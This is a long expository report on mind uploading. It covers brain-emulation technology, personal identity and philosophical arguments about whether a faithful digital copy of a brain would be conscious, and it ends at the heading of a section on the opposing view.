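# Mind uploading and the risk of losing consciousness: are copies of people conscious, and should biological humans be allowed to die out?

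## What mind uploading is and which questions it raises

Mind uploading means making a working copy of a person's brain processes on a computer. The copy, called an upload, would have the person's memories and habits, and would talk and make decisions much as the person did. No one has done this to a human or any other mammal. Researchers who study the technical side call it whole brain emulation, and philosophers have written about what the procedure would do to the people who went through it.

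Mind uploading is attractive because an upload has no body to age, and because people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to leave their biological brains behind, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) thinks in *Mind Uploading*. But an upload might behave exactly like the person and feel nothing. If a civilisation moved wholly into computers in the mistaken belief that uploads have experiences, human experience would end. The mistake might never be discovered, because the uploads would still work, joke and tell one another that they felt fine.

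### Ways of copying a brain

Many people expect destructive uploading to come first. In Chalmers's version, technicians freeze a brain, slice it into layers, and record where the neurons and other relevant parts of each layer lie and how they connect. They load this information into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave over time. Running the model produces the upload. Slicing has already destroyed the brain by then, so the person cannot return to it if the model turns out to be faulty.

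Gradual uploading keeps the brain working throughout. A tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour and its connections, and then takes its place, perhaps sending the work by radio to a computer outside the skull. The device moves on to the next neuron, and the next, until none of the originals is left. The old brain has gone at the end of this too, but at no moment did one system stop and another start. (Chalmers also builds an argument for the consciousness of uploads on this procedure.)

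Nondestructive uploading, which leaves the brain intact, would require a scanner that could track individual neurons and synapses from outside the head. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, judged that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be feasible. Mapping the connections between neurons, synapse by synapse, also requires dead, sliced tissue. With present methods, uploading would therefore destroy the original brain.

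Chalmers adds a more speculative possibility, reconstructive uploading, in which a future superintelligence rebuilds a person from scans, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. The distinction between simulating and emulating a brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues take from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, helps show how much this would require. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain was like,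 so a chatbot of a dead relative is not an upload in the sense that matters here.

Nobody knows how detailed a faithful emulation has to be. It might only need to model neurons and their connections, or it might also need to include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or even single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an experimental question.

### What consciousness is, and why physical knowledge seems to leave it open

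Philosophers of uploading call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person who bites into a lemon tastes something sour, while litmus paper turns red in the same juice but, nearly everyone supposes, tastes nothing. Consciousness is different from intelligence and from the ability to talk about one's feelings, both of which a good enough copy of a person would have by construction.

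Suppose the engineers who built an upload know everything physical about it. They can work out from its structure that it will wince, and perhaps complain, when someone offers it a virtual lemon. This kind of knowledge is enough to tell whether a system is intelligent, or whether an organism is alive, because those questions are about what the system does. But even a complete set of physical facts does not seem to be enough to tell whether the upload tastes anything.

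Chalmers illustrates the gap with the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room and knows all about the physical processes behind colour vision, but does not know what it is like to see red. If that is the right description of her, complete physical knowledge can leave a question about experience unanswered. The problem is greater with a mouse, because a full physical description does not appear to show what it is like to be a mouse, or even whether it is like anything at all. No one has a "consciousness meter" that could check whether the mouse is conscious.

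Philosophers disagree about how deep this goes. Daniel Dennett denied that there is any further fact to know. Ned Block holds that experience is physical but accepts that physical knowledge fails to settle questions about it, and Chalmers counts most materialist philosophers in this camp. Chalmers himself is a dualist, who thinks experience involves something in nature beyond the ordinary physical properties. The dispute matters less for uploading than one might expect, because even if Block is right that experience is entirely physical, someone could study the plans of an upload and still be unable to tell whether it has any experience.

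### Whether the copy is the same person

Even if an upload is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a twin who matches them molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if the original were killed, the twin's survival would not mean that the original had survived. So even if a copy is guaranteed to have the right experiences, the person may not have survived. This is the problem of personal identity, or what makes someone at a later time the same person as someone earlier.

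Chalmers uses the case of Dave, who undergoes nondestructive uploading, to examine whether an upload is the same person as the original. The next day there are two conscious beings, BioDave with the old brain and body, and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and it is natural to think that this is because he is Dave, in which case DigiDave is not. If the scan had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would have come out exactly the same. If he was not Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin.

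How a philosopher answers depends on what they think survival consists in:

- On a biological view, a person survives only if the brain or the organism does. Its defenders simply accept the conclusion.
- On a closest-continuer view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. While BioDave lives, he is the closest; once he is gone, DigiDave is. This blocks the step from the first case to the second, at the price of making DigiDave's identity depend on what happened to another body.
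- On a psychological view, what counts is the right continuity of memories and other mental states. DigiDave has that in both cases, so his claim to be Dave is good from the start. Unfortunately BioDave's claim is at least as good, and two beings with different thoughts can hardly be one person.

Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist comes from Derek Parfit, who wrote about cases in which the two halves of a brain end up in different bodies. Parfit stopped relying on identity in these cases and held that the original person bears the relation that matters, which one might call survival, to both resulting people. Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave in the same way, though this would not settle which of them owns his house.

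Gradual replacement offers an argument that a person can survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, then he is still Dave after 100 months. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to name a month in which a 1 percent change killed him, even though the steps can shrink to a single neuron, or hold that survival comes in degrees and that he dies gradually. The process could also be sped up, from years to hours to seconds. If none of those changes affects whether Dave survives, replacing his whole brain at once arguably shouldn't either. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages preserve his identity, much as a ship survives the slow replacement of its planks while a replica built from scratch is a different ship.

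Both arguments are somewhat persuasive, but they cannot both be sound. Chalmers leans towards optimism and would accept gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. Philosophers were also split in a 2009 survey about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Of the 931 respondents, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent the view that the person dies. The survey did not cover uploading, which raises the further question of whether the copy would be conscious.

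The question about consciousness and the question about identity combine as follows, if the uploading is destructive.

| Is the upload conscious? | Is it the original person? | What happens to the person | What is left if everyone uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Survives in a new medium | The same people, with experiences |
| Yes | No | Dies, and a conscious copy takes over | Other people, with experiences |
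| No | No | Dies, and nobody takes over | Systems that act like people, and no experience |
| No | Yes, in some thin sense | Has at best what Chalmers calls a "zombified existence" | Systems that act like people, and no experience |

In the second row, mass uploading would be mass killing, even if everyone uploaded had chosen it willingly. But experience would continue in beings with human memories and tastes, and someone who cared more about how much happiness there is than about whose it is might consider the result an improvement. If uploads are not conscious, both the people and the experience are lost.

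From here on, this report covers the lower half of the table. Its extreme case is full conversion, in which only uploads remain. Personal identity is mostly irrelevant to that problem, except when individuals ask whether to risk their own lives on the procedure. Nondestructive uploading would delay the loss of human experience, since the originals would keep having experiences for as long as they lived, but human experience would still end if they left no biological descendants.

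### How near the technology is

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into recording what neurons do in a living animal, mapping how they connect in a dead one, and building a computer model that fits the data. All three have advanced considerably since Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap in 2008. Tracing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first complete wiring diagram, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording lags behind, and no team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* called it plausible that recordings would pass 90 percent within years for animals with fewer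 than a million neurons.

The fruit fly is the most instructive case. Scientists have a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned that diagram into a working model. Each of its roughly 127,000 model neurons adds up the signals it receives, loses charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. The team took the strength of each connection from the diagram and adjusted only one number, which scales all the synapses together, until activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at the right rate. They then checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91 percent were correct.

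That is an impressive result for one free parameter, but the model captures only a small part of a fly. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, it leaves out direct electrical junctions between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as purely excitatory. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with even the ordinary resting activity of its neurons.

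In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross announced "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" (quoted in Futurism), and The Decoder covered the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few output neurons set commands such as "turn" or "go forward", and the body moves, which changes what the fly senses. The virtual fly finds its way to food by taste, stops to groom when dust collects on it, and then eats.

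The walking, however, comes from separate controllers that earlier researchers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands down from the brain. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The visual system runs, but it influences behaviour so little that the team calls it somewhat "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely absent. The team also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

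Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right, but Eon Systems reports no test of whether the virtual fly has the habits of the fly whose brain was mapped. A copy of a person would have to pass the human equivalent of that test.

A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is a cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy operation, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software picked out about 16,000 cells, and experts then needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to correct the errors. The first release contained 104 corrected cells. At that pace a whole brain would take around 150 million working years, so the job depends on better software. The software is improving fast, and the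 latest methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. Imaging one human brain in a decade would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Even for a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, according to a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that Schons cites in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

Computing power is the lesser obstacle. Lu and colleagues have already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, the number in a human brain, on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they took the wiring from medical scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average, so the model does not reproduce the actual connections between any person's neurons. Even a perfect map of those connections would not show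 how strongly each synapse acts or which chemical signals modify it. Researchers can fill such gaps by experiment in flies, but in humans they would mostly have to infer function from structure, which no one yet knows how to do reliably.

The overview page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade and at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. For a human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a timeline of "likely a few decades". Both forecasts are about matching activity and behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, so a human emulation could meet every standard they propose and it would still be an open question whether it is conscious.

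Preserving a brain for later copying is much further along, since it only requires keeping the structure intact. Plain freezing damages that structure. A 2026 preprint, reviewed in the forum post *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, shows rabbit brains full of large ice cavities after slow freezing. Cooling without ice requires so much antifreeze that the tissue shrinks, which makes it hard to tell whether the connections are intact. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids this problem by fixing the tissue chemically first. Technicians pump the fixative glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels, add antifreeze and then cool the brain for storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation announced in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* that the method had won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain, which judges inspected under an electron microscope after rewarming.

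In a study reported in 2026, Aurelia Song, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel of the company Nectome worked on pigs under conditions closer to a real death. They found that blood washout and fixation must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clotting blocks the vessels. That figure comes from a press report quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), which fairly criticizes the "magic leap" from there to mind uploading. The study is a preprint without peer review, and Future Timeline (2026) calls the prospect of revival highly speculative. In *Less Dead*, Nectome claims that its end-of-life procedure for humans keeps every synapse in enough detail to preserve long-term memories. Even if the procedure does store memories, nobody has read one back out of a preserved brain, let alone emulated such a brain.

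Chalmers observed that anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can already have their brain stored and leave instructions for it. People who do this have to decide in advance whether later generations may slice the brain and upload it or should wait until they can revive the original tissue, without knowing whether an upload would feel anything.

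## The view that a faithful copy would be conscious

Functionalists think an upload would be conscious if it copied the brain accurately enough. In their view, a brain has experiences because of how its parts affect one another, and the material of those parts matters only because it determines what they can do.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes the view precise by claiming that any functional duplicate of a conscious system has exactly the same kinds of experience as the original. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which a component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on outside inputs. It also includes rules linking these states to the system's outputs, but leaves out what the system is made of. Two systems are functional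 duplicates if they fit the same description and are in matching states at the time, so a sleeping copy of someone who is awake doesn't count. The description must be detailed enough to settle how the system would behave in any situation. For a brain, Chalmers expects that listing single neurons will be enough, though glia must be included if they turn out to matter.

This is a stricter requirement than behaving alike, so a functionalist can consistently say that an upload of a dead relative would be conscious but that a chatbot of the same relative isn't.

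### Why silicon starts level with neurons

Chalmers points out that it is as hard to see how a brain could have experiences as it is to see how a computer could. Neuroscientists are finding out which brain activity goes along with which experiences, but they still can't explain why any experience accompanies the activity at all. Brains support experience even though no one can explain how, so the lack of an explanation is no reason to think that computers can't. No one knows of a difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only one of them can support experience. Chalmers therefore assumes by default that both can.

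Chalmers gives a similar answer to more outlandish examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised so that each person plays the part of a brain component, and the philosopher John Searle imagined a brain's organisation reproduced in water pipes. Both thought it absurd that such a system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it would seem equally absurd for 100 billion cells in a skull to feel anything, if we didn't already know that they do. He accepts that the population would have experiences of its own if it really had the right organisation.

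The default argument establishes little by itself. We each know that our own brain is conscious, and we don't know of any conscious computers. But every known conscious brain has both living tissue and a particular organisation, so more examples of such brains can't show which of the two matters. Chalmers tries to separate them with a thought experiment that changes the material while keeping the organisation fixed.

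### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose that the material does matter, and that a person's silicon duplicate, which Chalmers calls Robot, has no experience. The person has a throbbing headache and is at a basketball game, where the crowd is shouting and the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job, as in gradual uploading, until the brain is a copy of Robot's. Because the brain's organisation never changes, the person cheers, winces and describes the uniforms at every stage just as they would without the surgery.

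If the experience present at the start is gone by the end, it either stops at a single replacement or fades over many.

If experience stops when a single neuron is replaced, the surgeons could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps instead. Experience would then either fade over those steps or stop at one of them. If it stops at one, that step can be divided again, until each step swaps only a few molecules. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that swapping a few molecules, with no effect on what the brain does, could end a full and vivid experience, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

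Not everyone agrees that a sudden end would need such a jump. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L falls as the number of active neurons falls. While L is above −0.25, H can settle at about 0.7 or more. When L is below −0.25, H can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could take a person from vivid experience to none. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys an equation of this kind. H would also pass through all the values in between on its way to zero, so experience would still fade, however quickly.

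The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines someone halfway along the series, whom he calls Joe. Perhaps Joe sees a tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of the roar of the crowd, and feels only a slight headache. Yet he raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. To the extent that beliefs depend on how a brain works, he believes what he says. Joe is conscious, attentive and sensible in conversation, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

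The argument assumes that a conscious, rational being whose mind is working normally can't be so badly wrong about its own experience. Chalmers thinks people have learned this from observation. He admits that Joe is conceivable, but denies that Joe could exist in the actual world. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, but the person's abilities fade with it. A dog has a poorer experience of colour than a human and is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience is supposed to have faded, yet he can still tell every shade of red apart. If Joe is too implausible to take seriously, then experience neither stops nor fades during the surgery, and Robot must have been conscious.

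Joe's statements are not evidence for this conclusion, although Chalmers expects that hearing such statements from friends with partly silicon brains would convince most people. The thought experiment guarantees that Joe and Robot will both say they see bright red, whether or not they do. The argument therefore depends on how plausible it is that someone's judgements about their experience could stop matching that experience when only the material of their brain changes.

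Critics sometimes present the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes it as an induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness survives the first replacement, then the next, and eventually all of them. The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers does not rely on this induction, because he allows that experience could in principle shrink a little with each neuron replaced. He rejects that possibility because of what it implies about Joe.

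The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) tentatively supported the view that computers could in principle have experiences, and their reasons included the gradual replacement argument.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument shows at most that Robot has experiences of some kind. Robot might still see blue where the person sees red. The people in between could then see intermediate colours without being wrong about how bright or varied their experience is, so none of them would be like Joe. Chalmers addresses this case with a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red).

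Suppose that the person does see red and the silicon duplicate blue, and that we examine the series after every 10 percent of the brain is replaced. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences. Say that one sees red and the other blue. Those two brains differ physically only in one region, at most a tenth of the whole, which is made of neurons in the first and silicon in the second. Surgeons now build a copy of the silicon region into the first brain as a backup, with a switch that determines which version is connected to the rest. When they switch to the silicon, the first brain becomes the same as the second in every way that matters, so the person's experience of an apple on the desk changes from red to blue. Each further flip changes the colour again. But the two circuits do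 exactly the same thing, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.

It matters that the switch affects only a small part of the brain, because if half the brain changed over at once, one could reply that the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier colour to compare with the present one. It also matters that the person is conscious throughout. Mogensen points out that normal experience may come in separate frames, as some researchers think, and that nobody would notice the gaps between them because nobody is conscious during the gaps. That can't explain why someone watching an apple change colour would fail to notice the change.

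Chalmers raises a further problem for anyone who still believes in dancing qualia. The molecules in everyone's brain change from moment to moment while their functions stay the same. If a change of material could alter how we experience colours without our noticing, our own experiences might be changing this way now.

Chalmers admits a few loopholes. A duplicate might see a very slightly darker red, since ten steps, each too small to notice, could add up to that much. More importantly for uploading, surgeons couldn't swap circuits between two systems that run at very different speeds. He replies that they could first slow one system down or speed it up, so that only the change of speed could affect the experience, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed had an effect that nothing else did. He is probably right, but uploads are unlikely to run at exactly the speed of a brain.

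In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen, he now favors the latter. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the dancing qualia argument depends on an ambiguity.

### Simulated storms and simulated computers

If these arguments work, experience depends on organisation alone. A common objection is that a simulation is not the thing itself, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers agrees about the storm, because wetness requires a liquid and a program that calculates the movement of air and rain contains none. But being a computer depends only on organisation. If a laptop accurately simulates a machine from the 1980s, the simulated machine runs the old programs and gets the right answers, so it really is a computer.

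The comparison can't show whether consciousness is like being a computer, which a simulation can reproduce, or like being wet, which it can't. Chalmers needs the replacement arguments to show that it is like being a computer, and someone who rejects those arguments can still hold that it is like being wet.

Chalmers concludes that, given the laws of nature in this world, the right organisation always comes with the right experience. He doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than organisation, which is why he can be both a dualist and a functionalist. A materialist could accept the same conclusion. People deciding whether to upload don't need a stronger claim, because the same laws would apply to their uploads.

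### Whether anyone could be as wrong as Joe

Searle imagined the surgery from the patient's side, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As the silicon spreads, the patient's field of experience shrinks. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." He knows what is happening to his experience but has lost control of what his body says about it. If this is possible, experience could fade without leaving anyone mistaken about it in the way Joe is.

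Chalmers replies that the patient's brain has no room for the horror. The remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. In the original person, that same activity went with enjoying a basketball game. Searle would have to say that it amounts to pleasure in a brain made entirely of neurons and to terror in one that is half silicon. This seems hard to accept, because it would mean that people's thoughts can change completely while everything their brains do stays the same. A critic would do better to accept the case of Joe.

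Some real patients make a case like Joe's easier to accept. People with Anton syndrome are blind, typically after damage to the visual areas of the brain, but insist that they can see. They appear to be wrong about whether they have visual experience at all, which is as large a mistake as any of Joe's. Stroke patients who deny that they have lost the use of an arm or leg are weaker evidence, because their mistake is primarily about a limb rather than their experience.

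Chalmers answers that these patients are no longer fully rational. The disorder has damaged the way they form beliefs, so they might believe anything, for example that they are Napoleon, whereas Joe reasons as well as he ever did. Blind patients who claim to see also bump into furniture, so their functioning has changed along with their experience, as it does when someone falls asleep.

Block objects, according to Mogensen, that Joe does have a disorder in the ordinary sense of the word, since Joe's introspection keeps giving false results. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his brain has the same functional organisation as a healthy one. But that assumes nothing can go wrong in a mind while its functional organisation stays the same, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks this gap in the argument is real, though he suspects that someone will repair it, because there is obviously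 something bizarre about Joe.

Anton syndrome shows that a conscious person can be completely wrong about a large part of their experience. It can't show that this happens in a brain that works exactly as before, because the patients' brains are damaged. But the syndrome does make the assumption about rational subjects look more like a generalisation from healthy brains than a law of nature, and nobody has yet been able to test whether it holds for brains with silicon in them.

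Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, also think it reasonable to doubt what people would report in the middle of the surgery. Anyone who needs Chalmers's argument already distrusts Robot's claim to be conscious. Joe makes the same claims as a result of the same processing, so it isn't clear why they should trust him more. Chalmers answers that Robot's case, by supposition, involves no conscious subject who could be mistaken, whereas Joe has experiences and is in a position to judge them.

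### Neither stopping nor fading

Mogensen is willing to grant the assumption about rational subjects. He thinks Chalmers has overlooked a further way for experience to go.

Imagine a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. It starts out as a bronze and ends up as something else, and for a while in the middle there is no fact of the matter about whether it is a bronze. But at no point is it a bronze of anyone other than Aristotle. Mogensen suggests that the surgery could affect experience in the same way:

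- At first the person definitely has the vivid experience of the game.
- Later it is indeterminate whether they have that experience, and definite that they have no other.
- By the end they definitely have none.

Nobody in this series sees dull pink and calls it bright red, as Joe does. It also isn't true of any particular neuron that the experience ended with it.

A biological theorist could have good reason to describe the series like this. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity in neurons, just as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons. It only becomes less and less clear whether it is still *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain.

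Some philosophers think that vague terms have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, experience would stop suddenly at one particular neuron. Mogensen doesn't find this as absurd as Chalmers does. He compares it to writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the sentence still describes bright yellow socks until it can no longer be read. In the same way, whatever carries an experience could gradually decay while the scene experienced stays vivid until the end.

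Another difficulty arises if the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that handle vision and leave the rest. One would expect the person to lose their sight and keep their hearing, and since they would still claim to see, they would be at least as wrong as Joe. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume holism, the view that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of one total experience. On this view, the neurons for hearing can't support conscious hearing by themselves, and if it is indeterminate whether the total experience exists, it is also indeterminate whether any part of it does.

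Holism is controversial, but Chalmers has accepted it, with some caveats. One of the main reasons to reject it is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But if Lamme is right, healthy people could have visual experiences that they can't notice or report, which undermines the assumption that rational people are generally right about their experience. Chalmers's argument is therefore doubtful if holism is true, and may well be doubtful even if it isn't.

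Functionalists can still object to the idea of indeterminate consciousness, because it seems that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a person. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find anything in between hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life evolved in small steps from single cells to humans, so a sharp line between the last unconscious creature and the first conscious one would be incredible. He also thinks that ruling out borderline cases in advance comes close to assuming that biological theories are false, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

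This is a better objection than Searle's, because it doesn't require anybody to have thoughts that their brain activity can't explain. It leaves open whether Robot is conscious. But if Mogensen is right, someone can deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that someone like Joe could exist, and people with about half their neurons replaced might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

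### Whether a computer could do a neuron's job

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that functional duplicates are possible, as he acknowledges. For an upload to be one, a computer must be able to calculate how every relevant part of the brain responds to every input. If neurons do something that no program can calculate, then no program is a functional duplicate of a brain. Chalmers sees little evidence that they do. He adds that discovering this wouldn't refute his principle, which would still hold for any duplicates that did exist. But the principle would then give no reason to think that an upload running on a computer would be conscious.

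The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, along with Block, raise a more practical problem, which Pober and Schwitzgebel summarise. The lengths of a neuron's branches affect when signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. The cell's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide spreads straight through membranes and acts on structures inside cells. Blood flow and glia also matter, and some changes build up inside a neuron for a long time before they affect its firing. A chip would have to reproduce all this well enough to leave behaviour unchanged, and probably only another neuron could do so. Pober and Schwitzgebel believe that consciousness can exist in very different materials, but they agree with the critics that the replacement argument fails.

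The problem is more serious for the surgery than for uploading, because a chip in a living brain has to absorb and release real chemicals in the right amounts. An upload doesn't have to interact with living tissue, so its program can calculate how nitric oxide spreads. The program would need far more detail than existing models have, but nothing in the list above looks impossible to calculate.

Still, the argument works only if the surgery is possible. Without a series of working brains between the person and Robot, there is no Joe, and so no reason to think the absurdity of his case bears on uploads. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if organisation guaranteed experience in those systems and in no others. But this only helps if at least one such series leads from living tissue to something else. If every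 workable substitute for a neuron is another kind of living cell, the argument shows that consciousness can survive a change of cells, but not that it can survive a move to a computer.

### What two scientific theories imply

Some scientific theories of consciousness support functionalism more directly, because they define consciousness by what a system does with information. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available throughout the system for use in speech, memory and planning. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that this happens when distant groups of neurons become active in one coordinated pattern. An accurate upload would have the same kind of workspace. Dehaene thinks simulations of the relevant brain architecture are feasible, and Mogensen quotes him as seeing "no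 reason why they would not lead to an artificial consciousness."

One can accept Dehaene's evidence and still reject his view of simulations. Every experiment on human subjects involves a workspace made of neurons, so a biological theorist can say that a workspace must be made of neurons to be conscious. Mogensen even counts the workspace theory as support for holism, since it links experience to patterns that extend across the whole brain. The theory therefore also provides some support for opponents of the fading argument.

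In attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where the limbs are. The model leaves out how neurons work and describes attention as a kind of inner awareness, which, on his account, is why people are convinced they have it. An upload would have the same model and the same conviction. If consciousness is nothing more than this, the upload would be as conscious as the person was. Those who think it is something more will say that Graziano has explained only why people claim to be conscious, and that an unconscious robot would make the same claim for the same reason.

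Other theories are less favourable to this view. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to a machine's physical structure rather than the program it runs.

### The Copernican argument

In June 2026 UC Riverside (2026) announced a new argument that consciousness doesn't have to depend on the biology found on Earth. It comes from the working paper by Pober and Schwitzgebel, and it avoids the problem of copying neurons because it involves no copies. It has three premises:

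1. Over its lifetime, the universe contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behaviour.
2. These species differ substantially in their materials.
3. Some of the species with different materials are conscious.

By sophisticated behaviour they mean complex ways of pursuing goals, communicating and cooperating, whether or not experience accompanies them. A thousand species would be one for every billion galaxies in the observable universe. This is a very cautious figure, as one survey of scientific estimates found a median of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. They use chemistry to support the second premise. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of alternative sets that would be about as good on certain measures. Silicon forms many more stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of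 Venus, than in water, so life in sulphuric acid might use silicon heavily.

The third premise is the Copernican one. Cosmologists assume that Earth has no special place in the universe unless they have evidence to the contrary. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) extend this to minds in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They say we should assume that humans aren't specially privileged in being conscious among all the species that behave in sophisticated ways. If only 2 percent of these species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suppose instead that at least 20 percent are, or 200 out of a thousand. It would then be odd if all 200 had the same chemistry as humans.

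One might object that it isn't luck that we are conscious, because only conscious beings can wonder why they are conscious, however rare consciousness is. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that the right comparison is with everything that *behaves* like an observer, because the question is which of those beings are conscious. This is a sensible approach, but it won't persuade someone who already thinks that behaviour is a poor guide to experience.

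The magazine Nautilus took the argument further than the paper does, asking why minds of silicon and metal might not be conscious if aliens made of different stuff might be. But going from one chemistry to another is a much smaller step than going from chemistry to computer chips. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite research according to which life with a backbone of silicon instead of carbon is almost certainly impossible, so even the silicon-rich aliens would have carbon chains. The two disagree about computers. Pober would assume that present chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel would keep an open mind, because he sees no good reason to exclude silicon chips once the materials of life on Earth are no longer a requirement.

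Schwitzgebel and Pober exclude "consciousness mimics" from their default, which could affect uploads. A mimic shows signs of consciousness because someone modelled those signs on another being's outward behaviour, for an audience that takes them as signs of consciousness. Their simplest example is a toy that says hello, and they also count large language models as mimics. A mimic could still be conscious, but its behaviour isn't a good reason to think so.

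A chatbot trained on someone's diary is clearly a mimic by this definition, while a whole brain emulation need not be, because it reproduces the causes of the person's speech. But if engineers can't work out the strength of every synapse from a dead brain, they might adjust the model until the family says it sounds right. They would then be selecting for outward signs, so the family could no longer treat a familiar voice and sense of humour as good evidence that the emulation is conscious.

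## The view that a digital copy would not be conscious

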